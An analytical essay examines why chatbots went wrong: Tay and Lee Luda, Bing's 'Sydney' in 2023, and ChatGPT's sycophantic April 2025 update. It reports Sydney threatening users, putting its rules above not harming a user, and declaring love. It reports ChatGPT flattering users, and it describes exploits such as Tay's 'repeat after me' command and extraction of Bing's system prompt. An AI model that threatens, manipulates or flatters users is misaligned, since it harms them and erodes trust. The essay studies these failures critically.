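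Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 made antisemitic remarks in its first few days, but it cannot have learned them from earlier users. Although Meta had announced that the chatbot would keep learning from the public, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in a footnote on the first page of *BlenderBot 3* that training would take place in large batches and that the model would not change while people were using it. The remarks must therefore have come from the model's existing training, from the web pages it looked up or from the conversation in progress. If Tay had worked like BlenderBot 3, it could have posted offensive replies without a command and without having learned anything from users.

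Hostile users can still make a chatbot's replies worse, even if it doesn't learn from them. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) estimated that about 30% of users were adversarial or toxic. They counted a conversation as adversarial if a safety program flagged more than 5% of its messages, and 60,128 of the 227,637 conversations they analyzed (26%) met that threshold. Human raters found 0.6% of the chatbot's replies inappropriate in standard conversations and 2.4% in adversarial ones. The model was the same in both, so the fourfold difference comes from what people said to it, not from anything it had learned from them. Some of the difference may be circular, since the chatbot's own bad replies could help get a conversation classified as adversarial.

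At 0.6%, Tay's 96,000 tweets would have included about 580 inappropriate ones, and at 2.4% about 2,300, so even these low rates would have given newspapers more than enough examples to report.

Meta later did train a new version, BlenderBot 3x, on the public's conversations, and it performed better than the original BlenderBot 3. Xu and colleagues built a program that predicts whether people would call a reply good or bad, and used its predictions as a reward signal. In a test on ordinary conversations, raters judged 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies to be good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. Inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%.

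An ablation with a smaller model shows which part of the user data helped. The researchers tried several ways of adding it and scored the results automatically:

| Training data added to the smaller model | Replies scored as good |
|---|---|
| None | 83.3% |
| Everything users wrote | 79.0% |
| Everything the chatbot wrote | 84.2% |
| The chatbot's replies, sorted into good and bad | 90.4% |
| The same, with a second round of sorting and training | 94.5% |

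The chatbot got worse when it imitated users without a filter and better when it learned from sorted conversations. The same program did the sorting and the scoring, which probably makes the last two results look better than they are, but human ratings of the full-sized model support the same conclusion.

Better replies were not automatically safer. In the most hostile conversations, the share of the small model's replies that were safe fell from 64.2% before it had any user data to 59.8% after training on the sorted replies. Adding examples that taught the model to change the subject when a conversation turned unsafe raised the share to 99.4%. The model then changed the subject too often, so the researchers also added examples that taught it to stay on the subject when there was no need to change it.

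### Rinna and Lee Luda

Rinna, Microsoft's Japanese chatbot, launched on the messaging service LINE in July 2015 and on Twitter at the end of that year. During the Tay affair, people cited it as the well-behaved counterpart to Tay. SoraNews24 (2016) reported that Rinna, after learning from Japanese users, complained about hay fever and talked obsessively about anime, and concluded that people get the chatbot they deserve.

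Rinna's developers, however, write in *りんな* (Wu, Ito et al., 2016) that everything it said derived from public websites. Its main chat program searched a collection of exchanges from the internet for the one most similar to the user's message and returned the reply from that exchange. If this is right, Rinna did not learn to talk like an anime fan from users who were anime fans, and it is not an example of a chatbot that learned from its users and stayed polite. Those users were not especially nice either. In the developers' list of the thirty phrases users typed most often, "die" is fourth, and it appears again further down in a different spelling.

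After news of Tay reached Japan, people on Twitter began asking Rinna about Hitler, and Kotaku's *Meanwhile In Japan, Microsoft’s AI Chatbot Has Become An Otaku* collected some of the replies. When someone told Rinna to praise Hitler, it replied that it loved him. It also said yes when people asked whether it respected him or considered him a god. But it also agreed when someone suggested that it hated him. Kotaku found such questions only in the 24 hours after the Tay story broke.

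This is close to the before-and-after comparison that is hard to get for Tay. As far as anyone can tell, Rinna was the same program on both days, but the questions changed. It praised Hitler because people invited it to, and a chatbot that tends to agree can do that without learning it from users. Some of the tweets that users didn't dictate to Tay may have arisen in the same way, though not the one about Gervais, since the question didn't mention Hitler.

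BlenderBot 3's audience changed in a similar way. Before the launch, Xu and colleagues ran a small trial, advertising the site to a limited number of people, and met much less hostility than they did after the press and social media took notice.

The Korean chatbot Lee Luda met the fate closest to Tay's. The start-up Scatter Lab launched it on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student, and suspended it less than three weeks later. Oh recounts in *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* that users first traded instructions for drawing it into sexual conversations. Others then found that it expressed dislike or hatred when they asked about lesbians or pregnant women. It also revealed what appeared to be real people's names and addresses. DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture* described the chatbot as effectively hijacked by its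 users, and Microsoft said much the same about Tay.

South Korea's privacy regulator found that Scatter Lab had trained Lee Luda on about 9.4 billion private messages collected through two other apps, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*. The chatbot answered users by choosing from 100 million messages written by women in their twenties. Lee Luda had therefore learned from people who were talking to their friends and partners and did not know that a chatbot would reuse their words. The users who asked about lesbians did not have to teach it prejudice, because unpleasant replies were presumably already among those 100 million messages.

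XiaoIce and Lee Luda both replied largely with stored messages, and neither needed live learning to do so, yet Lee Luda was out of service within weeks. Storing conversations lets a company filter them but does not ensure that it will. Scatter Lab relaunched Lee Luda in late 2022, after deciding to have it compose new sentences instead of reusing stored ones and to have three people check the training data for discrimination. Because the company made both changes together, a better record afterwards would not show which one had helped.

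| Chatbot | Whose words it used | When it took them in | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Public data, comedians, possibly its users | Partly unknown | Withdrawn after 16 hours |
| XiaoIce | Internet users and its own conversations | Continuously, after filtering | Hundreds of millions of users; removed from QQ in 2017 |
| Rinna | Internet users | Before the conversation | Praised Hitler when invited to; still in service in 2018 |
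| Lee Luda | Users of two other apps | Before launch | Suspended in under three weeks; relaunched in 2022 |
| BlenderBot 3 | Internet users and paid workers | Before launch | Antisemitic remarks within days; stayed online |
| BlenderBot 3x | The same, plus BlenderBot 3's conversations | In batches, after sorting | Better and less offensive replies |

### How the explanations fare

Learning from users may have contributed to Tay's failure. Microsoft's first statement supports this explanation, and Ju and colleagues' experiment shows that it is possible. But nobody has shown that Tay repeated planted phrases to other people, and BlenderBot 3, Rinna and Lee Luda produced similar offensive replies without learning them from their own users.

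The evidence against the "repeat after me" command is stronger. The trolls of /pol/ attacked Tay for almost six hours without much effect, then somebody discovered the command, and many of the worst tweets followed directly from it. Those tweets would not have existed without it, so it *probably contributed*. The users who exploited it probably contributed too, which supports that part of Microsoft's explanation. "Coordinated" may be slightly too strong, since Thomas found a crowd that shared a trick as soon as someone discovered it. An attack was also not enough by itself. About a quarter of BlenderBot 3's conversations were adversarial, but only 2.4% of its replies in those were inappropriate.

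Being on Twitter was not enough to cause Tay's failure, though some people blamed the platform. Rinna had been there for about three months before Tay, with some 30,000 followers, and no comparable scandal had forced Microsoft to withdraw it. Twitter was not necessary for a chatbot to go wrong either, since BlenderBot 3 and Lee Luda caused offense elsewhere. But Twitter did give Tay an audience, and dictating a slur to a chatbot is much more fun when it appears publicly under Microsoft's name than when only you can see it. Public posting therefore probably contributed, though without the logs from Kik and GroupMe, the only support for this is common sense and comparisons with other products.

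Chinese censorship may make XiaoIce a poor comparison for Tay. If people in China are careful about what they type, and platforms delete many prohibited posts, then XiaoIce learned from less offensive text than Tay did. This may explain part of XiaoIce's good record, but it can't explain why BlenderBot 3x improved after training on conversations with Americans, many of which were abusive. The trouble on QQ also suggests that censorship didn't stop XiaoIce from giving the kind of answer that censors care about most.

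Gaps in Tay's filters are another possible cause. Thomas found a special rule for Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the games industry, and Lee mentioned "a lot of filtering", but the filters evidently did not cover Hitler. Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, Zo, refused to discuss politics or religion and would leave a conversation if the user persisted. It lasted from 2016 to 2019, according to IEEE Spectrum. Its survival is only modest evidence that wider filters would have prevented Tay's failure. A tester quoted by the AI Incident Database described Zo as a censored Tay or an English version of XiaoIce, and if it was the latter, Microsoft may have changed far more than the filters.

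Thomas blamed poor software testing. He guessed that "repeat after me" was left over from early development, when only engineers talked to Tay, and that a proper check would have found and removed it. He admitted that he had no access to the code or to Microsoft's procedures, and the command may instead have been a deliberate feature that nobody thought dangerous. His conclusion holds in either case. The command let strangers dictate what Tay said without restriction, and a tester trying to misuse Tay would probably have found it, given that an ordinary Twitter user did so within a day. On the link-by-link standard, the lack of such a test probably contributed to the failure, because testing would probably have led Microsoft to remove or restrict the command, and the command probably made the failure worse.

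More testing of the usual kind might not have been enough. Microsoft ran user studies and stress tests before the launch, specifically to make conversations with Tay pleasant. Scatter Lab tested its chatbot Lee Luda on some 2,000 people for about six months and banned the biased and violent words that came up. In an interview in *Lee Lu-da 2.0* (채, 2021), Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, said this failed because the company had drawn its list of forbidden words from 2,000 people, but 820,000 then talked to the chatbot.

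## Did long conversations make Bing's chatbot hostile?

When Microsoft's Bing chatbot started insulting people in February 2023, the company blamed long conversations. Length probably did make some conversations worse, but in others the chatbot became hostile within a few messages, and other chatbots held long conversations without threatening anyone. The most likely reason for the difference is that Microsoft used an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, which had less training than the version OpenAI released a month later.

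### What happened in February 2023

Microsoft announced the chatbot on 7 February and gradually admitted people from a waiting list. Within days, users were posting screenshots of its replies, and Willison (2023) collected some of the strangest in *Bing*. Silicon Republic reported that when one user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing, the chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022 and called the user "wrong, confused and rude". It added that such screenshots were hard to verify, but that several news sites had received similar replies.

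The best-known conversation was with Kevin Roose, a columnist at *The New York Times*. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) recounts that the chatbot told Roose its real name was Sydney, it wanted to escape from the search engine and it was in love with him. Sydney was an old Microsoft code name for the project. The chatbot also wrote "You’re married, but you love me", according to *Bing Unbound*.

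GeekWire noted that Microsoft published its two reasons on the evening of 15 February, the day before Roose's column appeared. The reasons were confusion in sessions of 15 or more questions and mirroring of the user's tone. Microsoft introduced them with "we believe" and added that the mirroring took "a lot of prompting", so most people would never see it.

Mikhail Parakhin, the executive responsible for Bing, gave a more specific explanation on Twitter. A chatbot's input has to mark which lines the user wrote and which the chatbot wrote. Parakhin said that in long conversations the model mixed up the two. It then treated the conversation as a transcript to continue, and a transcript of an argument is most likely to continue with more arguing. He said people could cause this by making rude or strange remarks for several turns, until the model began predicting the user's next message instead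 of answering the last one.

Only the mix-up depends on length. A model that copies a rude user's tone can do so in its first reply.

### Short hostile conversations and long polite ones

Marvin von Hagen, a student, had posted what appeared to be the chatbot's secret instructions on Twitter. When he then gave the chatbot his name and asked what it thought of him, it looked him up and, within a few messages, called him a potential threat and said its rules mattered more than not harming him. Willison titled his post after another of its replies, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". Another early user, who had tried the chatbot only about four times, reported that it became defensive and suspicious over a harmless question about ASCII art (pictures made from typed characters).

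Hostility therefore did not require 15 questions, and a conversation that long was not enough to cause it. Microsoft's own XiaoIce averaged 23 turns per session, though it is a weak comparison because it mostly chose among stored replies and could not mistake itself for the user in the way Parakhin described. ChatGPT is a better comparison because it composed its replies word by word, as Bing's chatbot did, and since November 2022 it had let people talk for much longer than 15 questions. People tricked it into breaking its rules, but it did not threaten them or declare its love. In February 2023, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* that many of Bing's failures were new, or worse than anything he had seen from ChatGPT.

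These cases don't show whether length raised the risk. Microsoft had the data to find out. It said that about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, or at least 25 turns of one question and one reply each. Parakhin said most conversations had between one and three turns. If hostile replies were much more common in the long conversations, that would support Microsoft's explanation, but Microsoft did not publish the rates.

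Even such rates could mislead, because hostility can also make conversations longer. People tend to leave once they have the film times they wanted, but keep typing if the chatbot declares its love for them. People who set out to provoke the chatbot also stay longer than people who want a recipe. A fairer test would use only conversations in which the user was polite throughout, and compare the share of hostile replies at turn 3 with the share at turn 20.

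### What changed along with the limits

On 17 February, Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns. Users then had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier messages from the model's input. Parakhin called the limit the fastest solution available but admitted that it was not the best. *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* (Tom's Hardware) reported that Microsoft began to relax the limit four days later. Microsoft had doubled it by 8 March, according to Digital Trends (2023).

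| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | What else Microsoft changed around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | Cleared the model's input after each session |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 | Announced tests of a choice of tones |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 | Released a large batch of updates; the chatbot now declined to discuss Sydney or its feelings |
| 4 March | 8 | 100 | Had given most users the choice of tones |
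| 8 March | 10 | 120 | Cited steady progress on quality |
| June | 30 | 300 | Had moved to newer versions of the model |

Reports of threats became much rarer, and by mid-March GeekWire reported that Microsoft had quelled the chatbot's tendency to get into disputes with users. The timing fits Microsoft's explanation, but a five-turn limit would have reduced the trouble almost regardless of the cause. It prevented anything that would have happened after the fifth turn and stopped people from spending two hours provoking the chatbot, as a few had done.

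Microsoft was also making other changes to the product, which it updated daily. Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023) describes a set of changes that took two or three days to roll out. By 24 February, Mollman reports, the chatbot was ending conversations when people asked about Sydney. The choice of tones may have mattered most. Microsoft presented it as a switch between short, factual answers and longer, more creative ones, but Parakhin said it involved multiple changes, including different prompts and differently trained models. So when Microsoft allowed eight turns in early March, as Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023) reported, most users were no longer talking to the February chatbot.

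The first four increases could not test Microsoft's explanation, because they raised the limit to only ten turns and the company had said the trouble began after 15 questions. The increase to 30 turns in June could test it, because if length alone were enough to cause the threats, they should have returned on a large scale. Yet that same month, Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses* described the chatbot as "in a much better place" than in February, so something other than the limit must have improved.

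### An early GPT-4 with less training

Hubinger offered two possible explanations for Bing's behavior. Microsoft and OpenAI might have fine-tuned the model poorly. Or the model might be larger than ChatGPT's, and larger models might be harder to correct, which he called "the scary hypothesis".

In a comment under Hubinger's post, the writer Gwern Branwen developed the first idea into a detailed account. He proposed that Bing ran on an early GPT-4 that had not been through RLHF, the training in which models learn from human ratings. He suggested that Microsoft had instead fine-tuned it on sample conversations, perhaps including material from its older chatbots.

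A model fine-tuned on sample conversations learns to imitate them, and it keeps doing so as long as the user behaves like the people in the samples. If the conversation takes a turn that the samples don't cover, the model falls back on what it learned from the internet, where a quarrel is usually followed by more quarreling. Each odd reply then becomes part of the input for the next, so the errors accumulate. In RLHF, by contrast, the model's own insults score badly, so it learns to avoid them. It can also learn to return to a normal tone after a conversation has gone wrong.

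An invented example shows how this could make length matter for one chatbot but not another. Suppose a polite chatbot has a 1% chance of turning hostile at each turn. If it never recovers, about 5% of conversations will be hostile by turn 5, 14% by turn 15 and 40% by turn 50. If it instead has a 90% chance of becoming polite again at each turn after it becomes hostile, only about 1% of conversations will be hostile at any given turn, however long they last. Limiting length would help the chatbot that never recovers a great deal, but would hardly help the one that usually does. Microsoft's explanation and Gwern's are therefore compatible, since length may have mattered because the model could not recover.

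Gwern's evidence was indirect. Microsoft launched its chatbot less than two and a half months after ChatGPT came out, which he thought was too little time to build a system for RLHF and connect it to a search engine. Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's engineering work on responsible AI, had described the chatbot's preparation at some length, mentioning fine-tuning and automatic tests but not RLHF. The chatbot also repeated itself and its small oddities grew, as they tend to in models without RLHF, while ChatGPT usually recovered from such errors.

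Later statements confirmed part of this. On 14 March, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft acknowledged that Bing's users had been talking to "an early version of this powerful model" for five weeks (also reported in Fortune, 2023). Microsoft had received the new model in the summer of 2022. OpenAI said it finished GPT-4's basic training that August and spent the next six months making it safer and more reliable, partly with human feedback. In June 2023 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about using a version of GPT-4 without further training.

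These statements don't quite confirm Gwern's theory, though he thought they did. "More training" could as easily mean more RLHF as a first round of it, and Bird's silence on the subject is weak evidence, since a short presentation leaves out many things. When Parakhin discussed the choice of tones, he mentioned "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". Gwern took this to mean that Microsoft had only just begun to use RLHF, but it could also mean that Microsoft had been using it all along. The broader claim, that Bing's model had received less corrective training than the GPT-4 that OpenAI released, is much better supported.

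That makes GPT-4 in ChatGPT the most useful comparator for Bing. From 14 March, subscribers could hold long conversations with it, and many tried to make it misbehave. It still invented facts, and people still found ways around its rules, but no hostility like Sydney's emerged. A larger model is therefore not enough to produce such hostility, which refutes the strongest version of Hubinger's scary hypothesis. This is almost a comparison of the same model before and after further training, but it is imperfect because ChatGPT did not yet search the web and had different instructions.

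The lack of further training *probably contributed* to Bing's failure. Before the public had seen any bizarre replies, OpenAI reportedly predicted that an undertrained model would produce them. A correct prediction is better evidence than an explanation produced afterwards, even if the prediction was reported by unnamed sources. The complete absence of RLHF only *may have contributed*, because neither company has said that it was absent. RLHF also doesn't guarantee good behavior, as ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 showed.

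### The trial in India

Microsoft received a complaint about Sydney on 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Deepa Gupta, a user in India, wrote on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot had become rude after she compared it to a robot called Sofia. When she threatened to report it, it replied, "You are irrelevant and doomed." *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) quotes another reply from the same thread, "I do not care or respect your feedback". Semafor found another user on the forum who wanted Microsoft to remove or repair the bot, and a customer service representative who asked whether this was about Bing.

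*Fortune* could not confirm that Gupta's quotations were genuine, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a chat feature it had been testing in India since late 2020. Parakhin at first wrote that the chatbot had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

The trial tests several explanations because much of what people blamed in February was not yet present. Sydney insulted people before it could find front-page stories about itself and before the race that followed ChatGPT's success had begun, so neither can have been necessary for the insults.

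The evidence for Microsoft's own explanation is mixed. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* noted that the user had also become aggressive, which would fit a model that mirrors its user's tone. But according to Gupta, the chatbot turned rude first, after an unflattering comparison.

It is unclear which model she was talking to. Microsoft said in 2023 that the Indian trial had used "earlier models", and Parakhin explained that the trial had started with one of Microsoft's own models and improved gradually. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), an investigation by *The New Yorker* found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing's users in India in 2022, although OpenAI had advised against it. Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the two companies' joint safety board, which was meant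 to review such releases. A Microsoft spokesman denied that the tests had involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, also reports that the test lacked approval and adds that OpenAI's chief executive did not tell the company's board about it.

If Gupta was talking to GPT-4, she described the February failure three months before it happened, in a model that had received even less training. If she was talking to an older model, then two different models behaved much like Sydney, and the cause is more likely to be something they shared, such as their instructions or the conversations Microsoft trained them on. Microsoft could settle this by checking which model answered her.

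Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that conversations like his "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but a user had already reported one in the forum post, and Microsoft missed it because nobody understood the post.

### Search results about Sydney

Bing's chatbot could search the web, which by mid-February contained a great deal about it. Gwern argued that this created a loop. Users posted Sydney's strangest replies, journalists wrote about them, and the search engine indexed the posts and articles, sometimes within hours. When somebody then asked about Sydney, the model received descriptions of a vengeful, lovesick chatbot along with the question. A system that continues text in the most plausible way might well continue in that style. Gwern said that Bing was now retrieving his comments about the theory, as a warning to people who wanted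 to test it.

Von Hagen's exchange is good evidence that search results could trigger a hostile reply. The chatbot called him a threat after it looked him up and found that he had published its instructions. Without web access, the model would have had no information to distinguish him from other users.

But the loop cannot explain the complaint from India, since nobody was writing about Sydney then. Nor was it enough to keep the chatbot hostile. The web held far more about Sydney in June 2023 than in February, and Bing was still searching it, yet the chatbot behaved better. By then Microsoft had made it avoid the subject, which may have broken the loop. Some users did report Sydney-like threats in 2024 from Microsoft's Copilot, the successor to Bing chat. Gwern suspected that the model behind it had picked up the character from what people had written about Sydney. Search results probably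 contributed to exchanges like von Hagen's, but there is no sign that they mattered in conversations where the chatbot did not look up itself or its user.

### The character and its instructions

Other people suspected the system prompt. Several users got the chatbot to print a long list of rules, which gave its name as Sydney and described the rules as "confidential and permanent". A commenter under Hubinger's post suggested that being told to resist manipulation had made the chatbot combative, and that it had picked up some odd phrases directly from the list. Willison also thought the prompt controlled much of its behavior.

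Parakhin replied that the lists in circulation were incomplete, because the real prompt also contained sample conversations. Gwern at first called the lists fake, since a chatbot asked for its instructions can make some up. Others pointed out that different people had obtained the same text many times, and that the text changed when Microsoft updated the product. Gwern then conceded that the lists might be partly real, but thought nobody could tell which parts were.

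A chatbot instructed to keep its rules secret has a reason to refuse requests for them, and repeated requests soon lead to an argument. That would explain some of the hostility towards people who tried to extract the rules, but not the argument over the date, which began with a question about a film.

The obvious experiment is to give the February model a different prompt, or to give another model Sydney's prompt. Microsoft came close to the first when it introduced the choice of tones, but it changed the models at the same time. The best available comparison is the Indian trial, in which a chatbot called Sydney ran for about two years with few known complaints. This is weak evidence that the character alone was not enough, because problems could easily have gone unnoticed in a small trial with an inattentive help desk. The instructions may have contributed.

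### A hurried launch

*OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* (Dixit, 2023) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's team had cautioned Microsoft against moving too early. According to the newspaper's sources, described as people familiar with the matter, OpenAI said it would take time to reduce "inaccurate or bizarre responses", but Microsoft launched anyway.

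By the link-by-link standard, haste contributed indirectly to the insults if more time would probably have led to more training or better tests, and if these would probably have prevented the insults. The first link looks sound, because OpenAI used the extra time to train the model further, and the GPT-4 it released did not behave like Sydney. Haste in the weeks after ChatGPT's launch cannot have created the problem, since Gupta had already encountered it, but it probably led Microsoft to release the chatbot to the public without fixing the problem.

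Microsoft had tested the chatbot before its release. It wrote in April 2023 that it had adopted "state-of-the-art methods" beforehand to find and reduce possible harms. Bird described one method, in which the new model played a malicious user and held thousands of conversations with the chatbot. The same model then labeled the results according to guidelines from human experts. One of her examples was a user who wanted help planning an attack on a school.

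Parakhin said that his team had concentrated on accuracy, security and recognized kinds of harm, so the hostility came as a surprise. He also admitted that the simulated attacker was less creative than real users and "very nice by default". A test in which a polite program asks for forbidden information can show whether the chatbot gives it, but is less likely to show how the chatbot responds to a user who repeatedly calls it a liar. Spending more time on the same tests might therefore have achieved little.

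### Later research on long conversations

Microsoft's explanation looks stronger now than it did in 2023. In August 2025, on the day a family sued OpenAI over their teenage son's suicide, the company published *Helping people when they need it most*. It acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, the chatbot might correctly direct someone to a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI was describing a model with far more training than Bing's had received, so long conversations can cause trouble even in a model that has had RLHF.

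*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on the same tasks in two ways, with all the information given at once or split over several messages. Scores were 39% lower on average when the information was split. When all the pieces were put into a single message, the models did almost as well as on the original task, which suggests that spreading the information over several messages caused most of the drop. The models tended to guess at an answer early and then stick to it. This resembles the confusion about questions that Microsoft described, but the losses appeared with as few as two messages, so 15 questions is not a natural threshold. The experiment also measured whether answers were correct, not whether the models became hostile.

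*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied behavior closer to Sydney's. It identified a pattern of activity inside several openly available models that indicates how far a model is behaving like its usual helpful self. In long conversations, the models stayed close to their normal character when the user wanted help with programming, but drifted away from it when the user was emotionally vulnerable or asked them to reflect on their own nature. Models that had drifted were more likely to give harmful or bizarre replies, and holding the activity within its normal range reduced such replies.

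Roose had spent his conversation asking Sydney about psychology and its secret desires, the kind of topic on which these models drifted. A conversation of the same length about spreadsheets would probably have gone better. Drift still supports part of Microsoft's explanation, because it builds up over several turns and has less time to develop in a short conversation. Length probably contributed to Roose's experience, since the declaration of love came late in a very long session that a five-turn limit would have cut short. The same limit would have done little for von Hagen, whom Sydney threatened within a few messages.

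## Did thumbs-up ratings make ChatGPT flatter its users?

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made ChatGPT's flattery worse in April 2025, but it was already flattering people in March, before an update added a separate reward signal based on the ratings. Other companies' chatbots flatter people too. The ratings became the most popular explanation, although OpenAI had mentioned them only as one example of several changes that may have combined to cause the flattery.

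### From launch to rollback

At the time, most ChatGPT users were talking to GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated every few months. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how the company chose the April update. Engineers made many versions of the model with slightly different recipes. They put the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety into A/B tests, and the winner was a version called HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it every day.

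When OpenAI released HH on 24 and 25 April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users started complaining right away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring GG, the version it had released in late March. OpenAI wrote that the switch took about 24 hours.

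### The line about the user's vibe

The stopgap led outsiders to suspect the system prompt first. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had launched with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and that the team had found an antidote. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had got ChatGPT to reveal its instructions before and after the change. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows that the old version told ChatGPT to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking", while the new one told it to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Fortune (2025) also reported the old wording as a possible cause.

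Willison soon added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed the line about the user's vibe was not the cause, and that others had noticed it had been in the prompt for much longer. ChatGPT had therefore run with the same line without flattering users as it did in April, so the line alone was not enough to cause the flattery. It could still have made the flattery worse in combination with the new model. The only evidence against that is OpenAI's denial, which does not fit well with McLaughlin's remark.

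Changing the prompt reduced the flattery, but this doesn't show that the old prompt had caused it, because an instruction can evidently suppress flattery whatever its cause. *FIGS* (2026) tested models from several companies, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, for sycophancy under an ordinary prompt and under one it called factual. Every model broke fewer of the rules against sycophancy under the factual prompt, though breaches of two other rules became more common.

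The stopgap also spoiled a useful comparison. If OpenAI had only switched from HH back to GG, any improvement would have come from the model, but by Tuesday it had changed both the model and the prompt. For about a day before that, most users presumably had HH with the new prompt. Data from that day would show how much the prompt did by itself, but OpenAI published no figures and wrote only that the prompt change had reduced "much of the negative impact".

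### OpenAI's two accounts

In its first account, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had been trying to make ChatGPT's default personality "more intuitive and effective" and had relied too much on short-term feedback. Such feedback can mislead because people's first reactions can differ from their later judgment. Someone may enjoy hearing that his business plan is brilliant, then regret investing his savings in it. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not identify which change in the update had caused the problem.

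OpenAI's second account, three days later, was longer and more complicated. It listed improvements in how the model used "user feedback, memory, and fresher data, among others". Each had looked beneficial individually, but together they may all have "played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy". One example was an additional reward signal based on the ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favor agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment.

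Mackie described this kind of combination, but many summaries kept only one of its parts. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* merged the two accounts, describing the short-term feedback in the first as "specifically" the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions in the second. Futurism quoted OpenAI's sentence about the ratings and then its statement that "these changes" had weakened the main signal, but left out the words "in aggregate". A reader would naturally take "these changes" to mean the ratings. Georgetown Law joined the same two quotations and concluded that OpenAI had put heavier weight on user satisfaction.

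The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* mentioned that several adjustments had interacted badly, but it attributed the weakening of the main signal to the ratings alone. It also reported as fact that memory had made the effect stronger, although OpenAI had seen this only in some cases.

The *Times* investigation also names a single "culprit", the excessive weight OpenAI had given to exchanges that users liked. This claim deserves to be taken more seriously than a summary of a blog post, because the reporters had sources inside the company and describe several teams examining the ingredients of HH. Perhaps OpenAI became more certain after its early assessment. But the article doesn't explain how the teams reached their conclusion, or whether they had tried training the model without the other changes.

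The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarized that investigation but changed the explanation again, attributing the flattery to a deliberate effort to increase engagement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the product team cared a great deal about how often people returned, and that this was part of why HH was chosen. But the investigation does not establish that OpenAI trained HH on return rates, since a company can use them to choose between finished versions without using them as a reward signal in training.

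### How a new reward can weaken an old one

Engineers can weaken a reward signal by adding other signals, even if they don't lower its weight. In this invented example, a model can answer a question frankly or flatteringly, and before training it does each half the time. The main reward signal gives the frank answer 0.80 and the flattering one 0.70. Engineers then consider adding two signals, each with a weight of 0.2. One predicts the user's rating, and gives the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.8. The other measures how well an answer suits the user's earlier chats, and gives the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.75.

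With the ratings added, the frank answer scores 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90 and the flattering one 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.86. To see what training does with such scores, one can use a standard formula set out by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In an idealized version of RLHF, the probability of an answer after training is proportional to

p × e^(βr)

where p is its probability before training, r is its total reward and β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. The last column uses a β of 20.

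| Signals used (invented numbers) | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.70 | 12% |
| Main signal and ratings | 0.90 | 0.86 | 31% |
| Main signal and memory | 0.90 | 0.85 | 27% |
| All three | 1.00 | 1.01 | 55% |

The main signal still favors frankness by 0.10 in every row, but in the last row the two additions outweigh it because together they favor flattery by 0.11. Removing the ratings from the final version would cut flattering answers from 55% to 27%, and an engineer who tried this might conclude that the ratings were the cause. Another engineer who removed only the memory signal would see a fall to 31% and could conclude the same about memory.

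Either addition alone more than doubles the share of flattering answers, but the frank answer still scores higher, and only a test that counted flattering answers would show the increase. OpenAI had no such test before the launch, which may explain how each change could have "looked beneficial individually".

The update may have worked differently. OpenAI has not published the update's weights or explained how memory or fresher data would weaken a reward signal. It did know that one reward signal could counteract another. Its 2023 *GPT-4 System Card* describes adding a signal that rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests in the right way, and calculating how much weight that signal needed to overcome "undesired preferences" in the main one.

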